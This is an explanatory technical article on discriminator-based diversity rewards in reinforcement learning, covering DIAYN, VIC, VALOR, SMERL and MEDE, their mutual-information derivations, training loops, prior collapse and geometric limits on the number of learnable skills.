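# Discriminator-based diversity objectives in reinforcement learning: how they produce distinct behaviours and what they cost in task performance

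## What does it mean to reward policies for being distinguishable?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Training usually produces one way of doing a task, while a discriminator-based diversity objective is a reward scheme designed to produce several. It trains a group of behaviours together with a classifier, the discriminator, which observes a situation and guesses which behaviour led to it. A behaviour earns reward when the discriminator identifies it correctly.

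*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which six controllers learned to move a point across a square arena, four units on a side. The point starts in one corner and has to come within half a unit of a goal near the far corner. Its reward at every step is minus its distance from the goal, so slow or indirect paths earn less reward. Under an ordinary training algorithm, nearly every path ran straight along the diagonal. When the researchers added a reward for being distinguishable from one another, the controllers reached the goal by distinct routes, and each kept to its own route from run to run.

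### States, policies and skills

The point's position is the *state*, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The move it makes is the *action*. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the point got there.

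A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. One run is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, usually discounted as the sum of γᵗ·rₜ over the time steps t. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In the arena, that policy follows the diagonal, and the objective does not require finding any others.

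Most work in this area uses a single neural network with an extra input, the *index* z, instead of a separate network for each policy. The training program draws z at random at the start of each episode, here from six possible values, and keeps it fixed until the end. The network therefore computes π(a|s,z), and each value of z selects one policy. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) calls the policy for a fixed z a *skill*. A skill need not be useful, and one of the paper's simulated robots learned a skill for falling over. Before training, z has no meaning, and the network may learn to ignore it. If it does, all six skills are the same behaviour, which is close to what ordinary training produced in the arena.

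The discriminator, q(z|s), is a second network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each skill index z. It is trained by supervised learning, with the z that was drawn as the label. The policy's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that index. If skill 3 tends to stay near the left wall, the discriminator learns to associate positions there with z = 3. Skill 3 then receives more reward for going there, which strengthens the association.

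The discriminator receives states but not actions. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that an outside observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup does not move, so a difference in grip alone should not count as a different skill. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) add the more practical concern that if the discriminator received the raw actions, a policy could signal its index directly through them without changing the environment.

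The *task reward*, which many papers call extrinsic, is the reward the environment gives for doing the task. An *intrinsic* reward is one the learning algorithm generates itself, such as the reward for being recognisable. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which a policy learns from the sum of the two but researchers evaluate it only on the task reward. Rewarding diversity can therefore reduce task performance, because a policy can score well on the sum by going somewhere recognisable while its task return falls.

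### How much a state reveals about the policy

"Easy to tell apart" has an exact meaning in information theory, and two policies are enough to show it. Let a fair coin decide which of them runs. The uncertainty about the outcome is the *entropy*,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which for two equally likely policies is log 2, or about 0.69. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*; with base-2 logarithms the same uncertainty would be one bit.

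Now someone sees a single state from the episode. If one policy always stays in the left half of the arena and the other always in the right half, the state settles the matter and no uncertainty remains. If both policies run down the same diagonal equally often, the state settles nothing, and the remaining uncertainty is still log 2. *Mutual information* is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty left afterwards:

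I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

The mutual information is log 2 nats in the first situation and 0 in the second. Intermediate values can be slightly misleading. If each state indicates the correct policy nine times in ten, 0.33 nats of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.37 nats. This is barely more than half the maximum, even though someone guessing the policy from the state would be right 90% of the time.

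The maximum for N equally likely policies is log N, about 1.79 nats for the six in the arena. The quantity behaves like the logarithm of the number of distinct policies. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) illustrates this with three policies, one of which always ends in one place while the other two always end in another. Choosing each destination half the time gives log 2, and the duplicate policy adds nothing.

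Mutual information is also symmetric, so it equals H(S) − H(S|Z), which is large when the policies together spread over many states while each one alone is predictable. However, it reaches its maximum, log N, once every state identifies its policy, whether the routes lie metres or millimetres apart. Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, so they had each skill act as randomly as it could while staying recognisable. A noisy skill that runs close to its neighbour will stray into the neighbour's states and lose reward there, and this encourages skills to keep their distance.

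### Maximum-entropy training and SAC

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, already an established technique, rewards a policy for randomness by adding α·H(π(·|s)) to the task reward at every step, where H(π(·|s)) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state s. (H(Z), by contrast, is the entropy of the choice of policy.) The temperature α sets the weight given to randomness, and as α goes to zero the objective becomes the ordinary one. DIAYN (Eysenbach and colleagues) and SMERL (Kumar and colleagues) both run on an algorithm for this objective called *soft actor-critic*, or SAC, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The "actor" is the policy network, and the "critic" is a network that estimates how much reward and entropy will follow from an action in a given state. The actor shifts probability towards actions with high estimates, and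 the critic corrects its estimates against recorded experience. SAC keeps old experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs much less new trial and error.

SAC does not always find several solutions by itself in practice, although Haarnoja and colleagues list among the advantages of its objective that a policy can capture several near-optimal modes, giving equal probability to equally attractive actions. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) reports a test on a plane with four equally good goals, where the trained SAC policy consistently favoured the ones to the right and at the bottom. That policy was Gaussian, so its action distribution in any one state had a single peak and could not concentrate on both left and right at once.

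A more basic reason is that the entropy bonus rewards each policy for being unpredictable within a state, regardless of how the policies differ from one another. In the arena, all six policies could follow the diagonal with some random jitter and still earn the bonus. Rewarding them for differing requires a term that depends on z, which the discriminator provides.

### Why anyone wants several behaviours

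One reason to train a set of skills is exploration. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning the learner receives none until it happens to reach the goal. Skills that go to different places are more likely to reach it than a single policy making small random movements around its starting point. Even when reward is plentiful, a single policy can get stuck on a mediocre solution. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) gives such local optima as a main motive for training a set.

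Another reason is reuse. Running a simulator often takes few resources, whereas judging the result may take a person's time, so it can be useful to learn skills before anyone has specified a task. Once there is a task, one can pick the skill that scores best and train it further, or train a higher-level controller that uses the skills in sequence. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still describes the field's purpose in these terms.

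Kumar and colleagues wanted distinct policies to serve as fallbacks when the environment changes. Their example is a walker who remembers several paths through a forest, including some that are not the shortest, and takes another when a fallen tree blocks the best one. A policy trained only for the shortest path provides no such alternative. The corresponding procedure for a machine is crude but needs only one run of each policy in the changed environment, after which the highest-scoring policy is kept. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about a robot whose navigation policy uses only a few of the available goals and fails if those become unavailable.

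*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a user may want many of the good answers to a problem, not just one. It gives the examples of code that reverses a list, which can be written correctly in many ways, and drug molecules, several of which may tie for the top score.

These motives require different kinds of policies. A skill that turns somersaults may be useful for exploring what a robot's body can do, but it is worthless as a second route to the goal. For exploration and reuse, the range of behaviours matters far more than the return on any particular task. A fallback is of little use unless it does the task nearly as well as the original. Of the two best-known methods in this line of work, one suits exploration and reuse, and the other suits fallbacks.

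### From empowerment to SMERL

This line of research begins with an attempt to define what is worth doing when there is no task. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) drew on the board game Othello, where having more available moves is generally an advantage. They defined an agent's *empowerment* as the largest mutual information it can achieve between a sequence of its actions and what its sensors read at the end of the sequence. Empowerment measures the agent's control without specifying what the control is for, and it is zero when the agent's actions make no difference it can perceive.

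The older definition of empowerment also has the agent commit to its whole sequence of actions in advance. Gregor and colleagues at DeepMind showed how much this can underestimate an agent's control, using a grid world where the safe moves depend on the agent's current square and a wrong move leads to a trap. Action sequences fixed in advance soon end in the trap, so empowerment by this definition is very low, and longer sequences lower it further. Policies that observe the state before each step can cross the same grid safely. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC) therefore replaced action sequences with policies, trained a network to infer from the final state which policy had been running, and used the accuracy of that inference as the reward. On an ordinary grid where a random push disturbed one step in five, 30 policies learned to head for different, localised places.

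DIAYN, which Eysenbach and colleagues train without any task reward, keeps the principle but changes the method in three ways. The discriminator predicts the skill z from every state, not only the last, so the policy receives reward throughout the episode. DIAYN draws z from a fixed uniform distribution, because VIC's learned distribution came to favour skills that were already distinct, and the others got almost no training. It also trains with SAC, for the randomness described above.

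Achiam and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time and presented an early version in 2017. Their method, VALOR, gives the classifier a sample of states from the whole trajectory, so it can recognise a pattern of movement, such as going in a circle, as well as a destination. They also showed that VIC and DIAYN are special cases of one template, in which a policy encodes z into behaviour and a classifier decodes z from that behaviour.

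Two years later, SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning) added the task reward back. Every policy in the set earns the task reward, but it also earns the diversity reward only when its return is close to the best known. Other methods have since replaced mutual information with measures of distance between states, partly because mutual information cannot exceed log N. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the original idea to language models, where the behaviours are different ways of answering a question.

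DIAYN and SMERL raise the two most important questions about the method. The first is what makes the behaviours differ. This depends on the discriminator's reward, but also on the randomness in the policies and what the designer chose to record in the state. The second is how much task return the policies give up. This question hardly arises for DIAYN, which has no task. In the arena, policies lose return by taking longer routes. The diagonal from start to goal is about 4.9 units long, while a route along two walls is 7, and each extra step adds a penalty for the point's distance from the goal.

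## How does a discriminator's guess become a reward?

The diversity reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), is a practical substitute for part of a longer objective. Eysenbach and colleagues wrote the full objective for DIAYN as

F(θ) = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S),

where θ stands for the weights of the policy network, S for a state that the skills visit, A for the action chosen there and Z for the index of the skill.

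I(S;Z) is the mutual information between states and skills, which is high when the skill can be inferred from the state it visits. H(A|S) is the entropy of the action given the state but not the skill, which is high when the skills, pooled together, take many different actions in the same state. I(A;Z|S) is the extra information the action gives about the skill once the state is known. The objective subtracts this term as a penalty because skills should differ in the states they visit, not in how they act in a state they share.

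Both information terms are differences of entropies:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z)

After substitution, H(A|S) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out:

F(θ) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

This version is much easier to optimise. H(Z) depends only on how the training program draws the skill index, and a uniform draw gives the maximum, log N. H(A|S,Z) is the average randomness of each skill's actions, which SAC already maximises. The discriminator is used to reduce the remaining term, H(Z|S), which is the uncertainty about the skill after seeing a state.

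In their experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues multiplied the action entropy by α = 0.1. Because H(A|S,Z) equals H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S), this also cuts the penalty on actions that reveal the skill to a tenth. In practice, the algorithm therefore mostly maximises I(S;Z).

### Replacing the true probability with a learned one

Computing H(Z|S) requires p(z|s), the true probability that skill z was running when the state was s. Bayes' rule gives it exactly. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, write it in terms of d_z(s), the fraction of its time that skill z spends in state s:

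p(z|s) = p(z)·d_z(s) / Σₖ p(k)·d_k(s).

When all skills are equally likely, the probability of a skill given a state is that skill's share of the visits to the state. If one of four skills spends 6% of its steps in a grid cell, another spends 2% there, and the other two never enter it, the probabilities for that cell are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. A simulated robot has far too many states to tabulate visits this way, and the frequencies shift whenever the policy changes. DIAYN therefore trains the discriminator q(z|s) to approximate the probabilities.

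The error from this replacement has an exact form. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since log p = log q + log(p/q), averaging over skills and states gives

−H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s)] + E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))].

The last term cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only lower the total:

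I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

The two sides differ by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the discriminator's. Information theorists call this inequality the Barber–Agakov bound, and *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the same expression for the gap. Gregor and colleagues had already derived the bound for VIC, with the final state in place of S. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) works through the derivation for sequences of control signals.

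In the earlier example of two policies, where the state points to the right policy nine times in ten, the true mutual information is 0.37 nats. An untrained discriminator that always outputs 0.5 gives a bound of 0. An overconfident one that always assigns 0.99 to the more likely policy gives a bound of 0.22. The bound reaches 0.37 only when the discriminator assigns that policy its correct probability, 0.9.

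Because the bound holds for any q, a flawed discriminator cannot push the average reward above the true information. The reward can be too low, though, because distinct skills receive little reward until the discriminator has learned to recognise them, especially in unfamiliar states. Supervised training raises E[log q(z|s)], the only part of the bound that depends on q, and so closes the gap between the average reward and the true information for the skills' current behaviour.

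### What the reward pays

DIAYN replaces the task reward with r = log q(z|s) − log p(z). With four equally likely skills, −log p(z) is log 4, or about 1.39.

| Probability given to the skill that is running | log q(z\|s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.97 | −0.03 | 1.36 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.61 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −5.52 |

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) notes that, in this family of methods, the reward is zero when the discriminator guesses at random and log N when it perfectly recognises which of N skills is running. Gregor and colleagues interpret the reward as the logarithm of a count. With four skills, if the discriminator gives the correct one a probability of 0.50, the state has narrowed the candidates from four to about two, a factor of two, so the reward is log 2.

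The reward has an upper bound but no lower bound. A skill that enters states typical of another skill can lose several nats in one step. If the discriminator already recognises a skill with probability 0.97, becoming more distinctive can add only another 0.03 nats. The reward therefore strongly encourages skills to leave states that other skills use, but gives them little incentive to move further apart once they no longer overlap.

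If we replace q with the exact probabilities, the reward becomes log d_z(s) minus the logarithm of the average d_k(s) over the set. It measures how much more often this skill visits the state than the skills do on average. In the grid cell above, the average is 2%, so the skill that spends 6% of its time there gets a reward of log 3, about 1.10, and the one that spends 2% there gets a reward of zero.

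### The training loop

The algorithm alternates between acting, paying and learning:

1. Draw z uniformly from the N indices and start an episode.
2. In the current state s, sample an action from π(a|s,z) and let the simulator produce the next state s′.
3. Run the discriminator on s′ and compute r = log q(z|s′) − log p(z).
4. Update the actor and critic with SAC, using r as the reward and adding the weighted action entropy.
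5. Adjust the discriminator's weights to increase log q(z|s′), the probability it gives to the index actually drawn.
6. Return to step 2 with the same z until the episode ends, then go back to step 1.

Eysenbach and colleagues ran episodes of at most 1,000 steps and appended z to the state given to both the actor and the critic. They also used 300 units per hidden layer instead of SAC's usual 128, because the smaller networks could not represent many different skills. The loop has changed little since then. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) still describes the same two updates, reinforcement learning for the policy and supervised learning for the discriminator.

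At the start, the four skills behave almost alike, so the discriminator outputs about 0.25 for each and the reward is close to zero. The network's random initial weights cause slight differences between the skills. If the discriminator learns to output 0.30 for one skill in some region, that skill receives a reward of log(0.30/0.25), or about 0.18, there. This reward encourages the skill to visit the region more often, which raises the discriminator's output further.

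This feedback works because both networks are trained to increase the same objective, the lower bound plus the action entropy. The policy increases it by visiting states that make its skill easier to identify, and the discriminator increases it by identifying the skill more accurately from those states. In a generative adversarial network, the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real, so the two networks have opposing objectives and training can cycle. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* compares DIAYN's arrangement to a communication game in which the policy encodes the skill z as a trajectory and the discriminator decodes it. Eysenbach and colleagues credit this cooperation with avoiding many of the instabilities of adversarial training, and report that changing the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills.

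Although the discriminator and policy cooperate, learning is still difficult because the reward changes each time the discriminator improves. Gregor and colleagues met this problem with VIC, which worked with simple linear models and a few skills but failed when they substituted neural networks. They got it working again by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the discriminator with the policy fixed. They suspected that storing and replaying old experience would help, as it does elsewhere in deep reinforcement learning, and SAC does this.

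Improving a shared objective also doesn't guarantee the best set of skills. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with exact probabilities, the discrimination objective is a convex function of a skill's state distribution. Maximising a convex function, unlike minimising one, can lead to any of several separate peaks, depending on where the search starts. They concede that the peaks may all be nearly equally high. Eysenbach and colleagues report similar results across seeds, which fits that possibility, although similar-looking skills don't rule out a better set.

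### Why the constant stays in

With a uniform prior, −log p(z) is the same at every step. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), a paper on robot skills, says the reward needs this term only when the prior is not uniform, and Achiam and colleagues likewise drop it as a constant. Dropping it is correct as long as all episodes have the same length, since every policy then receives the same total bonus from it.

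The constant matters a great deal for many simulated robots because their episodes end when they fall over. Suppose the discriminator recognises a skill with probability 0.97 at every step. Without the constant, the skill receives −0.03 per step, which adds up to about −30 over 1,000 steps but only −0.3 if the robot falls after ten, so falling early is better. With the constant, it receives 1.36 per step, or about 1,356 for the full episode and 14 for the early fall. Achiam and colleagues avoided the issue in their version of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, by giving a small penalty for a fall instead of ending the episode.

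Eysenbach and colleagues give another reason for keeping the constant log p(z) term. Suppose episodes never end and every skill eventually breaks down in the same way, with all its sensors dead. The discriminator can then do no better than give each of the N skills probability 1/N, so without the constant, each skill would receive a reward of log(1/N) at every step after the breakdown. Subtracting log p(z) makes that reward zero, so the program can end the episode at the breakdown without changing which behaviour is best.

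The same problem arises in adversarial imitation learning, where a program learns to copy demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how positive rewards favour survival and negative ones favour ending the episode, whatever the task requires. DIAYN's constant replaces one bias with the other. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted their robots to stay upright, so the bias towards survival suited them. They say one can remove the constant for mountain car, a small benchmark where the car should reach the hilltop quickly and end the episode. They also say the reward is never negative with the constant, which assumes that the discriminator does at least as well as chance in every state. That assumption fails when a skill enters states that the discriminator associates with another skill, as the lower rows of the table show.

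### Why single states

VIC gives a single reward at the end of an episode, so the learning algorithm has to determine which of many actions led to it. Achiam and colleagues ran VIC, DIAYN and their own VALOR with the same learning algorithm, and all three produced broadly similar ways of moving. DIAYN learned faster, which the researchers attributed to its denser reward, given at every step.

The disadvantage is that a sum of separate judgements ignores order. Suppose one skill circles a room clockwise and another anticlockwise, visiting the same places equally often. If the state records only position, I(S;Z) is zero, although an observer could tell the skills apart. Adding velocity to the state solves this case. VALOR handles order more generally because its classifier receives the changes between eleven states spread along the trajectory. It does not receive the states themselves, so it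 cannot distinguish two skills that stand still in different poses. In the comparison, DIAYN was the more likely method to produce skills that went to a fixed position and stayed there.

Skills can overlap in some states even though the discriminator judges each state separately. Eysenbach and colleagues placed an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The skills overlap in the hallway and earn roughly zero reward there, but reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so they pass through the hallway to reach rewarding states in the room.

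### Letting the discriminator see actions

A good deal of work on diverse policies rewards policies for differing in their actions, which DIAYN discourages. *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out that several methods for training groups of policies amount to maximising I(A;Z|S), the term that DIAYN subtracts. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (Cohen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) does this with a discriminator. Its method, MEDE, adds log q(z|s,a) to the task reward, where the discriminator q takes both the state and the action as input.

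They prove that this has a direct connection to the KL divergence between policies, which earlier methods had computed explicitly for each pair. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the probabilities that two policies i and j give to an action is

π(a|s,i) / π(a|s,j) = [p(i|s,a) / p(j|s,a)] · [p(j|s) / p(i|s)].

The last factor does not depend on the action. After taking logarithms and averaging over policy i's actions, one obtains KL(πᵢ‖πⱼ). Doing the same with i and j exchanged gives KL(πⱼ‖πᵢ), where the last factor appears upside down. In the sum of the two divergences it cancels:

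KL(πᵢ‖πⱼ) + KL(πⱼ‖πᵢ) = E[log p(i|s,a)/p(j|s,a)] + E[log p(j|s,a)/p(i|s,a)],

where the first average runs over policy i's actions and the second over policy j's. If one policy goes left nine times in ten and the other goes right nine times in ten, and both visit the state equally often, each average is 0.8·log 9 and the total is about 3.5 nats. A single classifier can thus stand in for a separate calculation on every pair of policies.

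The chain rule for mutual information makes the difference from DIAYN precise:

I(S,A;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(A;Z|S).

A state-action discriminator rewards actions, as well as states, that reveal which policy is acting. Policies could earn the action reward by each settling on a different fixed action, which is why Cohen and colleagues regard action entropy as essential to their objective. At full weight, the entropy bonus is H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S), and its second term exactly cancels the extra action reward. This leaves I(S;Z) + H(A|S), which is DIAYN's objective without the penalty on such actions.

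In experiments on three simulated walking robots, with five random seeds each, MEDE's policies became distinguishable sooner than those of DIAYN with the task reward added. On two of the robots, DIAYN needed nearly 500 iterations to catch up. MEDE's policies were also easy to tell apart from their states alone, so on these robots the different actions produced different movements. The experiment does not isolate the effect of giving the discriminator actions, because MEDE also differentiates log q(z|s,a) with respect to the action and passes that gradient straight to the policy, while DIAYN's policy learns from the discriminator only through a reward. Cohen and colleagues attribute MEDE's speed to this gradient.

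Measures of diversity based on actions suit walking robots, since nearly every action moves the body. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a football simulator where they work less well. If a single idle player at the back of the pitch takes random actions that have no effect on the attack, such a measure still gives the team a high diversity score. The paper also compares three routes across a five-by-five grid, two near the diagonal and one along the edge. One standard action-based measure gave the same score, log 2, for the two diagonal routes as for a diagonal route and the edge route. Another rated the two diagonal routes as more different from each other (1/2) than from the edge route (1/8). DIAYN's restriction to states prevents these failures, but makes the learning signal slower.

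### What action randomness adds

DIAYN uses action entropy to push skills apart. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by varying the entropy weight α for a point moving in a box. With a low α, the skills travelled far in different directions but missed large parts of the box. Raising α made them visit a wider range of states, but raising it further made them hard to tell apart. The researchers settled on α = 0.1 by trial, as a compromise.

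How the learning algorithm handles entropy seems to matter too. Achiam and colleagues trained DIAYN skills that moved around less than those in the original work, and they suspected that their learning algorithm, a plain policy gradient, was the cause. Its entropy term encouraged random actions in the states a skill already visited but did not account for how the policy affects which states come next. SAC, which the original work used, counts future entropy as part of an action's value, so it also rewards moving to states where the skill can act more randomly. The two implementations also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess.

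The outward push also depends on the environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with two skills and three actions in which the push disappears. Each skill's first action takes it to its own state, which no later action can leave, and the skill then chooses uniformly at random among the three actions. The state identifies the skill perfectly and the actions have maximum entropy, so the objective reaches its maximum, log 2 + α·log 3, for every positive α. Entropy separates skills only where random actions could lead a skill to a state that another skill visits, which cannot happen in this example.

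### Why the prior is fixed

Gregor and colleagues allowed VIC to learn p(z) as well, by choosing high-reward skills more often. The idea is reasonable on paper, since mutual information depends on the prior and some priors give more of it than others. Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the best prior for a given set of skills. If ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits, the prior should maximise Σ p(z)·(ℓ(z) − log p(z)), and the solution is

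p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z)).

Suppose the discriminator typically gives one skill a probability of 0.9 and three others 0.3 each. The formula then assigns half of all episodes to the first skill and a sixth to each of the others. With more practice, the first skill becomes easier to recognise. Bayes' rule also raises its probability in any state it shares with the others, because it runs more often. The next update therefore gives it an even larger share of episodes, leaving the other skills few in which to improve. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that accumulate to those who already have them.

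The effective number of skills is exp(H(Z)), where H(Z) is the entropy of the prior over skills. It equals N for a uniform prior over N skills, and about 3.5 when one skill has probability 1/2 and three have probability 1/6 each. In runs that started with 50 skills, learning the prior cut the effective number roughly tenfold on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and on two small control problems. Skills trained with a learned prior also did badly in a test of 600 imitation tasks, where the program had to find the skill closest to a given trajectory. Reducing the action entropy did less harm in the same test. Learning the prior was optional in VIC, and Gregor and colleagues kept it fixed and uniform in their grid world with 30 skills.

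In *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*, Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) reproduced the collapse with 20 skills in three environments, using five seeds each. Their own method also learns how often to practise each skill, but it favours the skills whose practice is currently improving the discriminator most, so it moves on once a skill stops producing gains. Its prior did not collapse, and on Half-Cheetah the skills looked distinct earlier than with uniform sampling. Lintunen and colleagues conclude that DIAYN's case against learned priors is overgeneralised, and they attribute VIC's collapse to its optimiser, a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. Their conclusion about learned priors is sound, although their evidence for faster learning is a visual comparison of plotted trajectories. Their explanation of VIC's collapse is less convincing,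 because Eysenbach and colleagues derived their learned prior from the formula above, without REINFORCE, and it still collapsed. The collapse seems more likely to come from rewarding skills for already being recognisable rather than for becoming more recognisable.

A fixed uniform prior gives finished skills as many episodes as unfinished ones and makes training hard when N is large. Achiam and colleagues kept sampling skills uniformly but let N grow. Whenever the classifier's probability for the correct skill reached about 0.86, they increased the number of skills by half and added one, for example from 8 to 13 to 20. With this schedule, VALOR learned 64 skills on Half-Cheetah substantially faster than when it started with all 64. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026), which gives several discriminators separate parts of the robot's observations,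 still uses a fixed uniform prior.

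## What behaviours appear when there is no task reward?

DIAYN trains only on the diversity reward and action entropy, so its objective has no term for walking, jumping or reaching a goal. Researchers can work out on paper which skills score best in a very small environment, but for simulated robots they have to train the skills and observe the resulting behaviour.

### Two skills on a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues analysed an N-by-N grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right and stays put if it walks into the outer wall. The agent has two equally likely skills. Episodes are long enough for the share of time a skill spends in each cell to settle to a fixed value.

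Suppose that action entropy has no weight, and that one skill covers the top half of the grid evenly while the other covers the bottom half. Each cell then identifies the skill that visited it, so the mutual information is log 2, the maximum for two skills.

Many other pairs also reach log 2, because the two skills only have to avoid sharing cells. Examples include a left–right split and a pair in which each skill stays in its own corner. The DIAYN paper nevertheless calls the even split the "unique optimum" in its main text and refers to the appendix for the proof. The appendix proves only that the even split is one optimum, and it mentions the left–right split as another.

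Action entropy narrows the choice. With four moves its maximum is log 4, about 1.39 nats, which a skill reaches by choosing all four equally often. A skill that keeps to the top half can do this everywhere except in the row along the border, where one of the moves would take it into the other skill's half. Eysenbach and colleagues credit those cells with three quarters of log 4. Each half has N border cells out of N²/2, so the average loss is

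(2/N) · (1/4) · log 4 = log 4 / (2N).

On a 10-by-10 grid with entropy at full weight, the loss is 0.07 nats out of a possible 2.08 (log 2 + log 4). The even split is close to optimal and gets closer as the grid grows, but the proof does not show that it is the best pair. The calculation also assumes that the skill stands still a quarter of the time on the border, although no action keeps it in place away from the outer wall. If the skill instead chooses among the three remaining moves, the loss is slightly smaller, so the conclusion still holds.

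A skill that stays in a corner does worse on this version of the objective. Only the two moves into the walls keep it there, so its action entropy is at most log 2, half the maximum. The entropy term therefore favours skills that roam over large regions.

It also favours short borders, because the skills lose entropy only there. On a 10-by-20 grid, a border across the short side lowers entropy by 0.035 nats, and one along the long side lowers it by 0.07. If a narrow doorway joins two rooms, the skills lose the least entropy when the border is at the doorway, with one skill in each room. The entropy weight of 0.1 in the robot experiments makes these effects ten times weaker relative to the mutual information.

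### Skills as corners of a shape

The grid analysis fixes the number of skills at two. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) covers the case where an algorithm can spread probability over any number of policies. The analysis assumes a finite number of states, leaves out action entropy, and lets the algorithm choose p(z) instead of fixing it.

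The analysis represents each policy by its state distribution. With three states, this distribution is a list of three numbers that sum to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. The environment rules out some points. If every episode starts in state 1, for example, no policy can spend all its time in state 3.

If two distributions are achievable, so is any mixture of them. Tossing a coin at the start of each episode to decide which policy to run gives a distribution halfway between the two, and a single policy can always achieve the same distribution. The achievable distributions therefore form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and no dents, whose corners are called vertices.

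When the reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is proportional to the average reward across states, weighted by the share of time the policy spends in each. This is a linear function of the state distribution, so some vertex of the set of achievable state distributions always has the highest return. Conversely, every vertex is optimal for some reward function.

Mutual information also has a simple form in this picture:

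I(S;Z) = E[KL(d_z ‖ d̄)],

where d_z is the state distribution of skill z, d̄ is the average over all skills, and the expectation runs over z. To maximise this, an algorithm should put probability only on the policies farthest from the average, and these lie at vertices. Every skill it learns is therefore optimal for some reward function. This is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the reward function need not be one that anybody cares about. A skill for falling over could be optimal for a reward that pays for lying on the floor.

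The same geometry limits the number of distinct skills. At the maximum, all the skills in use have the same KL divergence from the average. With |S| states, the average distribution has |S| − 1 unknowns, and the shared divergence is one more. Each distinct skill gives one equation, so |S| skills determine all |S| unknowns. Unless the vertices happen to be arranged in a special way, as when four points lie on one circle, there can be at most |S| distinct skills, and any others are duplicates. There can also be fewer, as in one of the paper's three-state examples, which has only two.

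The polytope, however, can have as many as |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and four actions, maximising mutual information yields at most ten distinct skills, while there may be about a million policies that are each optimal for some task. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine conclude that these methods do not, in general, find all the optimal policies, however many values z can take. Including actions in the mutual information raises the limit to |S|·|A| skills, but in their worked example this version covered three of the six vertices, no more than states alone did.

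This seems to conflict with the grid analysis, since a skill that wanders over half a grid does not lie at a vertex. But the grid had only two skills, which already reached their maximum information of log 2. With more skills, an algorithm could divide each half further and gain more information. For robots, the limit of |S| matters little in practice. Their positions and speeds vary continuously, so they have infinitely many states, and the researcher's choice of N limits the number of skills long before |S| does.

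The paper's main theorem concerns preparation for an unknown task. An agent starts with a state distribution ρ, an adversary picks a reward function, and the agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*. The agent's loss is its regret, the difference between the best achievable return and the return of ρ*, plus KL(ρ*‖ρ), which penalises moving away from ρ. By the theorem, the best ρ against the worst-case reward is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information, and the loss is then equal to that maximum.

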